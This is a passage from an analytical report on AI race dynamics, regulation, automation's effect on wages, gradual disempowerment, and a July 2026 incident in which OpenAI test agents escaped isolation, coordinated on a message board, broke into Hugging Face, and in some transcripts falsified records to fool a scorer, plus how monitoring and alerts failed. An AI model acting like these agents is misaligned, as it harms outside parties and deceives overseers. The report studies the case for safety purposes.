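With Gan's figures, this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all three companies, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%. Together they would count the whole hazard, whereas a racing company counts only its own third. The order of arrival would also stay the same, so no company would have to worry about losing the prize.

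In the main example, the racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule lowers the risk to 6%. If only one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the common rule's.

Gan's result supports Anthropic's view that a common rule would do much more than a lone pause. But in this model a lone pause still lowers the risk, and rivals slow down rather than speed up. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the companies would race at an assumed speed. Safety effort is fixed in the main example, so the example can't test the argument that a careful company needs to stay at the frontier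 to study the most dangerous systems.

### Pauses, an accord and binding law

Competition didn't stop OpenAI from slowing down later in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused other training and the use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported that it had also shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

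Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests. The company then halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

A company that cared only about finishing first would not have paused for those weeks. The pauses fit Fudenberg and Koh's model better, since a visible accident can convince each firm that the danger is high and that its rivals think so too. The companies may also have feared lawsuits and new laws, in which case institutions influenced them before any regulator acted. But each company decided for itself when to stop, what safeguards were enough and when to start again.

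In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", or slow the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies. These calls are not binding, but they may help each company expect restraint from the others.

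On 29 September, the heads of the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that those controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. According to its text, the steps might one day become law. The accord also calls for the companies to meet regularly to set standards, which may raise antitrust concerns.

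Gan expects the accord to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race, because each company can still choose its own speed. In one calculation, every company must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. The companies respond by moving their remaining resources from serving customers to capability research, and the risk falls from 75% to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common limit on speed, the risk would be 4%. Gan's model leaves out what auditors might discover, so it doesn't show that audits are useless.

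Laws can bind unwilling companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Illinois has also turned to legislation for audits. New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier models, doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

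Voluntary rules may have helped produce the binding ones. GovAI writes that safety frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the New York law, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. A company can withdraw its promise, but the promise may still have a lasting effect if a legislature copies it first.

A legal duty to test a model can change its design, because a developer who finds a fault before release has a reason to retrain it. However, none of these laws sets the kind of common speed limit Gan studies, and rules that apply when a company releases a model may not cover how the company uses it internally. Gan similarly argues that turning the accord's four promises into law would make them compulsory but still let each company go as fast as it liked.

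### If nobody knows how to build a safe system

All these remedies work only if developers who slow down can use the time to make their systems safer. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows by the same amount every month. If it didn't grow at all, delay would only prolong the time people live with dangerous systems, and even companies under a common rule would see no reason to slow down. Similarly, an auditor can check whether a company followed the best known safety method, but if no known method works, the company could pass every audit and still build something that kills people.

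This is the best argument against relying on regulation, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold it more strongly than almost anyone. It is less decisive than it looks, because incentives also affect whether anyone finds a method that works. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race to superintelligence would probably leave less time and fewer resources for alignment research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research. Racing would also promote secrecy, so the public would hear less about the risks. A rule can therefore improve designs indirectly, even if the people who write it know nothing about neural networks.

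A rule can also forbid people to build the system at all. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to work on superintelligence. States would put large collections of advanced AI chips under international monitoring, outlaw research into more powerful AI methods, and be ready to use force against a country that continued the work. Such a halt is itself a very demanding institution, because it needs inspectors, a shared definition of what is forbidden, and governments that believe each other's reports.

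Their position is consistent. They think design determines what happens once someone builds a superintelligence, and that only institutions can stop people from building one with present methods. But they don't expect a better algorithm in time, so in their view human survival now depends on whether governments can agree.

Based on the models of competition, agreement would be hard because each country would be tempted to cheat. A halt that everyone obeyed would leave their relative positions unchanged, so a country that secretly continued would gain a lead. The more it valued that lead, the stronger the temptation would be. Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden capabilities suggests that inspection would matter at least as much as the wording of a treaty. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on cyber discussions between the United States and China for more than a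 decade, told Hendrix that trust was low from the beginning. He thinks that no global agreement is possible without the two governments, and that it would take a serious incident to bring them to a meaningful conversation.

The governments would also have to decide when to lift the halt. If they required proof that a superintelligence would be safe, the halt might never end, because testing a finished one would mean building it, which would break the halt. If they accepted weaker evidence, they would need to agree on what counted before companies and states that stood to profit claimed to have it.

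## Who benefits when AI systems do as they are told

Suppose that developers have solved specification and control, so that every AI system does what its owner intends and lets people correct it. Two countries could run identical systems, and most people could still be well off in one and poor in the other, depending on who owns the systems, who receives the income from them and who decides what they do.

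### Who gets the income

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) argues that automation moves particular tasks from people to machines. Economists have often modelled new technology as something that makes workers or machines more productive at everything they do, which the paper argues misses this effect. Making a shirt, for example, involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and sales. A machine may take over one of these tasks without making anyone better at the others.

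In their model, tasks lie along a line of length 1, from *N* − 1 to *N*, and people's advantage over machines grows along the line. Machines and software do every task up to a point *I*, and people do the rest. Automation moves *I* up. The invention of new tasks that suit people moves *N* up. In the simplest version, where each task receives a fixed share of spending, labour's share of income is *N* − *I*. Total wages are then

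$$\text{wages} = \text{output} \times (N - I)$$

Automation affects total wages in two ways. Its *displacement effect* lowers labour's share of an industry's income, because machines do more of the tasks. Its *productivity effect* raises output, which increases demand for the tasks that people still do. Total wages can therefore rise or fall, although labour's share always falls.

Suppose an economy produces 100 and people do 60% of the tasks, so they earn 60. AI then takes over enough tasks to leave people with 25%, and output doubles to 200. Total wages fall to 50, and the other 150 goes to the owners of software, machines and other capital. The displacement effect alone would have cut wages to 25, but the productivity effect restores 25 of the lost 35. If the government taxes the owners' 150 at 20% and pays the proceeds to workers, workers end up with 80.

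| | Before AI | With AI, no tax | With AI and the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Payments to workers | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Workers' total income | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 150 | 120 |

The algorithm is the same with and without the tax, but both groups gain from it only with the tax. A rate of about 7% would bring workers back to 60, and a rate of about 47% would preserve their original share of income. The example leaves out the costs of a real tax, which might discourage some of the investment that doubled output. Still, workers would have 70 even if a third of the revenue never reached them. The totals also don't show differences within each group. A nurse who keeps her job might earn more than before while her former colleague earns nothing.

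The quality of the technology matters too, because mediocre automation can be worse for workers than excellent automation. With labour's share at 25%, output would have to reach 240 before wages recovered to 60. If the software is only slightly better than the people it replaces, output might rise to just 110, and wages would fall to 27.5. Acemoglu and Restrepo expect the risk to workers to be greatest where those replaced were already low-paid.

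Creating new tasks for workers has the opposite effect, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the *reinstatement effect*. In the example, if new tasks raised labour's share from 25% to 30%, wages would return to 60 without any tax. In the nineteenth century, machines took over some work, but other inventions created jobs for machinists, conductors, managers and financiers. About half of employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed.

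### What has happened to jobs so far

Acemoglu and Restrepo used the model to explain changes in American wages since the Second World War. They found that total wages had grown more slowly over the previous three decades and barely grown over the last two. They attribute this to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with fewer new tasks and weak productivity growth. But they infer changes in tasks from changes in each industry's labour share that relative costs don't explain, so something else that weakened workers, such as the decline of unions, could be mistaken for automation. Their estimates are consistent with several separate measures of automation and new tasks, however.

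The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* reports that American output per person has roughly doubled since 1980, while the median worker's real wage has grown by barely 10%. Output per person is an average, so part of its gap with the median wage probably reflects differences between high earners and everyone else. The comparison can't show how much technology contributed.

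Most of those years came before language models. For the recent period, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published an update from Stanford in August 2026 whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. But they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Employers may be keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners, though a hiring slump in those occupations could have other causes.

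The lack of a broad effect is not very surprising, because people in the American survey from August 2024 used generative AI for at most 3.5% of working hours. That is too little to move many tasks from people to machines, so the lack of an effect is weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do most jobs.

### Changing the technology or sharing the proceeds

A government that wants workers to gain from AI can redistribute income, or it can encourage developers to build technology that raises demand for labour. Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) find in *Steering Technological Progress* that the second policy, which they call steering, is more valuable when the social safety net is less efficient.

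Suppose developers could instead build a tool that assists workers. It would raise output to only 160 but leave labour with 45% of income, so workers would get 72 and owners 88. Under full automation, workers earn 50, and a transfer of 22 would bring them to the same 72. If the whole tax reaches workers, owners keep 128, so automation plus a tax is better for them and no worse for workers. If only a quarter of it reaches workers, the government must collect 88 to deliver 22, which leaves owners with 62 and makes the assisting tool the better choice. Owners do equally well under the two policies when about 35% of the tax reaches workers.

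In this example, the best design depends on how well the tax system works. Someone who judged the two algorithms only by output would choose automation in every country, including those where most of the tax money is lost before it reaches the intended recipients.

Steering technology can't protect wages indefinitely. Korinek and Stiglitz find that as technology devalues labour, the benefits of steering rise and then decline. For example, a tool that sacrifices 40 units of output may be worth having if it adds 20 to wages, but not if it adds only 1. Past a threshold, policy should shift towards redistribution, and steering should focus more on improving people's lives than on making them productive.

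People may also want jobs for reasons other than income. Korinek, in *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the premise that every able-bodied worker should be able to get a well-paid job, either because work gives life meaning or because paying people in other ways is politically too difficult. If work gives life meaning, workers who receive 80 in the first example could be worse off than when they earned 60.

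### A state that no longer needs its citizens

The tax in the example requires a government that is willing to collect it and pass the money on. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that governments would stay willing once they no longer needed people's work. They argue that people could lose almost all influence over their future without any AI system seizing power.

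Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly than this report does, applying it to how well economies, cultures and states satisfy what people want. People influence these systems deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also simply because these systems can't run without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

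In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and workers have received around 60% of output for over a century. Firms therefore mostly pay people to make things that other people want. If AI replaced workers, households would have less to spend, and production would shift towards what those with money wanted. A firm that kept people in charge of its decisions would fall behind faster competitors, and students would have less reason to train for work that AI might soon do. In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably but have little say over what the economy produces. In the worse version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

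Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage it could do. If AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could survive without healthy human followers. Developers could also use AI to test many variations of a message and find the most persuasive one long before people had learned to resist it.

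The argument about the state relies on a comparison with *rentier states*, which live largely on outside income such as oil revenue. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to give them a say, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. An oil state still needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did their work, the government might be even freer to ignore its citizens.

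The comparison with oil states suggests only a possible danger. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it has remained one. Institutions that exist before the money arrives may survive it, which is a reason to decide how to tax and share AI income while workers still have bargaining power.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can pay for lobbying and advertising that make it easier to replace more. Remedies can also backfire. In the wage example, the tax solves the income problem, but workers now get 30 of their 80 from a state that used to depend on their taxes. This gives the state more power over them, so good government becomes more important.

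Each AI system can follow its instructions while the economy or the state as a whole moves away from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. They propose tracking this change with measures such as AI's share of output and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

### Whether obedient advisers would prevent it

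*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes on the paper, accepts that most people might lose power but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, competition among easily copied software could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. On this view, money would concentrate among a few people, who could still decide what to buy and which culture to support.

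The critic asks how the leaders of the main AI companies and countries could lose control. There might be only dozens of them, and if alignment is solved, they could have truthful, superintelligent assistants to warn them of disaster and help them reach agreements. They would also have time to react, because the process is gradual. The critic guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

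One reply from members of Kulveit's team, in the discussion below the notes, was that a warning doesn't solve a collective action problem. A leader might knowingly accept a deal that makes him rich and powerful for a hundred years and then hands everything to his AI. Each person who accepts such a deal puts pressure on the rest, because anyone who refuses may fall too far behind to matter later. Even when everyone would gain by cooperating, talks can fail because there may be no obviously right way to divide the gains.

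Good advice also helps only if people listen to it, and leaders already choose bad advisers when better ones are available. To make the strongest case for the other side, the critic describes companies that stop offering truthful AI because customers prefer flattery and the truth makes the companies look bad. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o makes this easier to imagine, although the company soon withdrew it. But the critic expects that employees, at least, would want truthful systems for their own use.

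Another reply was that the critic hadn't said whom the systems would serve. An AI system that runs a government department could be aligned with the state as an institution, and officials might then end up approving decisions they no longer control. Or it could be aligned with one person, such as the president, which would come close to a personal dictatorship. Someone who shared Kulveit's view gave Britain's tax authority as an example of the first possibility. It still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has little say in how anyone spends it.

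Another commenter pointed out that British kings did not lose power smoothly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne to a rival who accepted tighter limits. That history looks more like a violent takeover than a slow loss of influence. This weakens the example, although a king who keeps his title but loses his power still shows that formal authority can mean little.

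The two sides also disagree about whether owning capital would protect ordinary people. Kulveit's side argued that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. If AI does all the work, people who lose their property can't earn more and may go hungry, like a pensioner who loses his pension. Kulveit's side added that most Americans had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies. Another participant replied that this restriction would exclude most AI systems too, so although it explains how a few people could pull ahead of everyone else, it doesn't explain how machines would.

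The critic's case is stronger on whether every human would lose power. The replies show how leaders could fail to cooperate, but they give little reason to think that failure is likely when so few people would have to agree. Whether a few leaders keep power may not make much difference to most of the population, though. A nurse with no job, no shares and no influence over her government has lost her say over the future either way.

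### Whether handing over decisions is a loss

Kulveit and colleagues tend to treat handing decisions to AI as harmful in itself. The critic objects that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand control to aligned systems that would decide better. The objection is plausible for many decisions. If triage software reliably ranks patients better than tired nurses do, patients benefit when the hospital relies on it.

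Handing control to software is easier to accept for a hospital than for a country, for two reasons. Patients broadly agree on what the software should aim for, and the hospital can return to its nurses if the software gets worse. Citizens don't agree on a target, and a government that handed over its army and courts might be unable to take them back. People may also value having a say for its own sake, as they do when they prefer an elected government to a competent appointed one.

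### Better tools for whoever is in charge

If alignment means obedience to a particular group, then better alignment gives that group more power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that surpasses people in virtually every cognitive capacity. They think a misaligned AGI might take over. But a tyrant can't carry out a long plan with a system that ignores his orders, so large-scale misuse is practical only if the system is reasonably well aligned with him.

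The trade-off between preventing an AI takeover and keeping AI from being used as a weapon isn't inevitable. If developers aligned a system with the interests of everyone whose welfare counts, there would be no excluded group for it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a partial form might prevent a takeover without making the system a reliable weapon. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish a system that shares a group's present goals from one that keeps following the group as its goals change. The second kind is less likely to become misaligned over time, but more dangerous if the group's goals become harmful or someone else takes the group's place.

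In practice, they argue, many current techniques do make misuse easier. The methods that train a model to be helpful and honest work equally well for a developer with bad aims, and a small amount of further training can remove a model's restrictions. They quote the creators of constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles with feedback from another model, as acknowledging that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Even corrigibility has this drawback, because if a system accepts any correction, some people may redirect it towards harm.

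Better alignment still lowers the total risk when a system that obeys whoever controls it is less likely to cause a catastrophe than a misaligned one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a powerful system causes a catastrophe 10% of the time if it is obedient and 40% of the time if it is misaligned. If better training raises the chance that it is aligned from 50% to 90%, the total risk falls from 25% to 13%.

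| | Before better training | After better training |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from misalignment | 20% | 4% |
| Risk from misuse | 5% | 9% |
| Total | 25% | 13% |

The risk of misuse nearly doubles, but the total risk halves. Now suppose the people in control are much worse, so that an obedient system leads to catastrophe 50% of the time. The same improvement in training then raises the total risk from 45% to 49%. Whether progress in alignment makes people safer therefore depends on who gives the orders, which is a question about institutions.

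Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard their argument as speculative, since nobody has built AGI and alignment methods change quickly. They are more confident that less racing between developers, outside risk assessments and clear legal liability should make both takeover and misuse less likely. Other policies have mixed effects. Publishing a model's weights lets independent researchers study its safety and prevents a few companies from monopolising it, but it also lets anyone remove its restrictions.

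They expect social measures to have more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover. A court or regulator can restrain a person who wants to misuse a system, but not a system that is assumed to be already powerful enough to disempower everyone.

### Designing for people outside the control room

Developers can still affect who benefits by training a system to refuse some requests. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments are limited in what they can do to their citizens partly because soldiers and officials sometimes disobey. A model that refused to track peaceful protesters or help rig an election, even for the government that bought it, would preserve part of that limit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that GPT-4 resists giving answers considered harmful even when its designers ask for them.

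Such refusals seem to conflict with corrigibility, but a developer could build a system that declines an order while still letting its owner switch it off or retrain it. People would stay in control of the system, but the refusals would offer protection only until the owner removed them. An autocrat with the weights and a few skilled engineers could do that easily. Requiring an outside body to approve such changes would make this harder, unless the autocrat also controlled that body. The choice of which orders to refuse also depends on whose values the developer specifies.

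Design also affects whether an AI system replaces workers or assists them. A developer could train the triage model to decide alone, or to show a nurse the two facts in a patient's record that she is most likely to miss. Deployment can then change the result. Penda used a general-purpose model to assist its clinical officers, but another clinic might use the same model to employ fewer of them.

The state sets some of the costs that influence what developers build and hospitals buy. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human labour comes with payroll contributions, minimum wages and safety rules, while AI has few equivalents. Suppose a nurse's wage is 50, her employer pays another 10 in contributions, and software that does her work costs 55. The hospital saves 5 by replacing her, but without the contributions she would be cheaper. Charging a similar contribution on the software would also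 make her cheaper, without any change to the algorithm. If the next version costs 5, a modest charge will not save her job, and her income will depend on whether anyone taxes the hospital's savings and pays her a share.

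## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and its rival explanations

People who disagree about what determines AI's effects have each cited the Hugging Face breach as evidence for their view. Unlike the trials, the breach has no control group, so any account of its causes depends on records, a few later experiments and the candour of the company that ran those experiments.

In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym test to measure how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The AI agents taking the test were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many got around both restrictions, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Hugging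 Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that they had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests of this kind.

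### What the agents knew

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. As the attack accelerated, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly took part.

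The agents had instructions to use one particular weakness in each target program, with a warning that any other approach would fail. Their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway because they thought the attack would help the group cheat and because they were inclined to help their peers.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they had, so the attack could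 not have improved their scores.

The outside report is much better evidence on these points than on others. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flag. They couldn't run the research model themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say they took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. They also say that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, although they stand by their conclusions. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training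 or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so OpenAI is the only source on both.

### Causes from training to management

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, traces part of the behaviour to training. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning that agents had written during one of the training runs behind the research model. As the run went on, the agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and training sometimes rewarded this. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original obtained the original, copied it and earned a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

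According to the technical report that OpenAI released the same day, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed fairly constant during training, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that the agents had generalised from legitimate training in which collaboration helped them.

We would expect these trends if training caused the behaviour, but OpenAI claims only that the rewards "may have contributed". Measuring how much they contributed would require training the model again without rewarding the out-of-bounds behaviour, then giving it the same test. Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment made comparisons of that kind, but nobody has published one for this model.

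The test also encouraged cheating. Before the breach, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved problem was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, which would be at least 269 problems if the estimate applies to the whole set. That is more than 198, so if the estimate is right, models had already produced correct answers to some of these problems, presumably by other means.

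OpenAI had let some agents reason at far greater length than its products allow, and those that reasoned longest were the most likely to join the board and rarely gave up. OpenAI now plans to reward agents more widely for stopping safely or for reporting that a task is broken. Removing the impossible problems might also have prevented this breach, but the model would still respond to an impossible task by attacking whatever systems it could reach, and customers set impossible tasks too, usually without knowing it.

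The evidence about deployment is more striking. In its products, OpenAI runs a model with a harness, a system prompt that encourages it to stay within bounds, filters against dangerous hacking requests, and a second model that can review risky actions. It left these out of ExploitGym because it wanted to see the models' full abilities. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises outside systems while working on ExploitGym problems. It found that the production harness and system prompt can reduce this propensity by a factor of more than 100.

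A hundredfold change without retraining is far larger than any harness effect in the benchmark studies, although those studies measured skill rather than misbehaviour. The figure deserves some caution because the technical report calls the experiments preliminary, and OpenAI gives neither the underlying rates nor the number of runs alongside it. One passage attributes the change to ChatGPT's harness and another to that of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The result also reassures OpenAI's customers, and nobody outside the company has reproduced it.

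Even if the figure is right, the risk of a breach might not have fallen a hundredfold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 agents are running and one in ten would attack an outside system. A hundredfold cut would leave about ten attackers instead of 1,000. Ten might have been enough in July, when a single agent started the main message board and another found the first working way into Hugging Face and told the rest.

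OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the version it was running in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This slightly overstates what the monitor could have done at the time, because by August OpenAI's engineers knew what to look for. But a monitor that only reads wouldn't have lowered the models' scores, so wanting to measure their full abilities was no reason to leave it off.

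Monitors of this kind depend on models reasoning openly. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. In the cases they saw, the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer rather than people and made little effort to disguise their reasoning, but a later model might disguise it.

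An alert also has to reach someone who will act on it. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff repaired it, but the leaders of that response didn't understand the significance of the message board, and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in began.

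| Layer | What went wrong | Change that might have prevented the breach | Who could have made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Rewards reinforced out-of-bounds behaviour | Penalise such behaviour as soon as it appears | Teams that train the models |
| Task | Many problems had no known solution, and agents rarely gave up | Remove broken problems and reward agents for reporting them | Test designers |
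| Deployment: instructions | The test left out the production harness and prompt | Keep the instructions about staying within bounds | Testing staff |
| Deployment: monitoring | Nothing read the agents' reasoning during the test | Run the existing monitors and stop the test on a serious alert | Safety and security staff |
| Deployment: isolation | The barrier had flaws that nobody knew about | Add independent barriers behind it | Security engineers |
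| Organisation | Staff saw warnings, but the tests went on | Halt tests until someone has explained the warning | Managers |
| Law | No outsider had to check how OpenAI ran internal tests | Require audits or impose liability | Legislators |

Any one of several of these changes might have been enough to prevent the breach, just as removing any one part puts out Rothman's lamp. The evidence is therefore not enough to identify a single layer as the cause. Someone who picks one is partly judging who could have acted and who should have. A researcher who trains models may look first at the rewards, while a senator may look first at the missing law.

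The easier remedies for this breach, though, were in deployment and management. OpenAI already had the monitors and needed only to extend them, whereas it says that the scale of its training runs makes it hard to ensure that agents can solve every problem as intended. But a monitor protects only the places where someone has switched it on, and better training would improve the model's behavior in unmonitored places too.

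Since July, OpenAI has tightened isolation, extended monitoring, changed its training and rewritten its rules for responding to alerts. Because it made these changes at once, even a long period without a breach wouldn't show which one had worked.

### A textbook case of misaligned aims

In the Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls the breach a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. He argues that early language models only imitated human text, as people who dismissed this danger had said, but that developers now also train models to complete long tasks, which gives the models goals. He describes these goals as succeeding at the current task, repeating whatever has worked before and gaining abilities that would help with many tasks.

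Alexander wrote before the detailed reports came out, and they support much of what he says. Training had rewarded similar behaviour, and OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own problems to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Alexander assumed that nobody had told the AI not to hack other companies, so he conceded that in some sense it was only doing what it was told. That concession looks too generous given the outside investigation, which found that the agents ignored instructions about which method to use. This is misalignment even in the narrow sense, because OpenAI had set the target before the test began.

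Other findings fit his account less well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, which is odd for a system whose goal is to succeed at its own task, though many of them had little time left or thought they had already spoiled their chances, and other agents put pressure on them. Another agent hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, then carried on when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. The agents look more like members of a crowd than machines with one fixed purpose, and OpenAI's own list of causes includes agents adopting goals from one another. In tests by Shen and colleagues, teams of agents had also behaved worse than single agents.

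The harness result also complicates the argument that aims decide everything. If a different prompt and harness make an aim almost disappear, people can still manage it from outside. Alexander could reply that a more capable system may be less influenced by its prompt, and the breach doesn't rule that out.

Alexander, crediting Samuel Hammond, distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a rogue AI that has escaped its servers and is trying to evade human control. He puts this breach in the first category. The breach shows that agents can obtain power that nobody gave them, which was one of the main points on which critics disagreed with Yudkowsky and Soares. It is much weaker evidence about whether agents would resist being switched off. Many of the leading agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, apparently without warning.

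### A company that switched off its safeguards

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Kate Klonick (2026), a law professor at St. John's University, blames OpenAI. She argues that the company disabled its own safeguards, misconfigured its containment and exposed another firm to harm, then described all this in a way that advertised how powerful its models were. She worries that lawmakers who accept that description will choose the wrong remedy, such as a bill, introduced the day after OpenAI's disclosure, that would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment and testing, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to third parties.

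OpenAI's later admissions about missing monitors and ignored warnings strengthen her case considerably. But her claim that the models escaped because "someone left the door open" goes too far, since OpenAI had tested the barrier and the agents got through it by finding flaws that nobody knew about. The claim also doesn't explain why the agents looked for a way out, which ordinary software doesn't do. Her proposals don't depend on explaining this, however, since a company liable for the damage would have a reason to fix both the barrier and the model.

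Existing law is hard to apply to this case. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow News, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that hacking is a crime only if done knowingly, and that OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face. The agents recognised that they were breaking the rules, but they can't stand trial.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 cases. IBTimes UK points out that these were not 80 successful attacks. The state wants fines and a court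 order. The order could matter more because it might change how OpenAI runs its tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on any of these claims.

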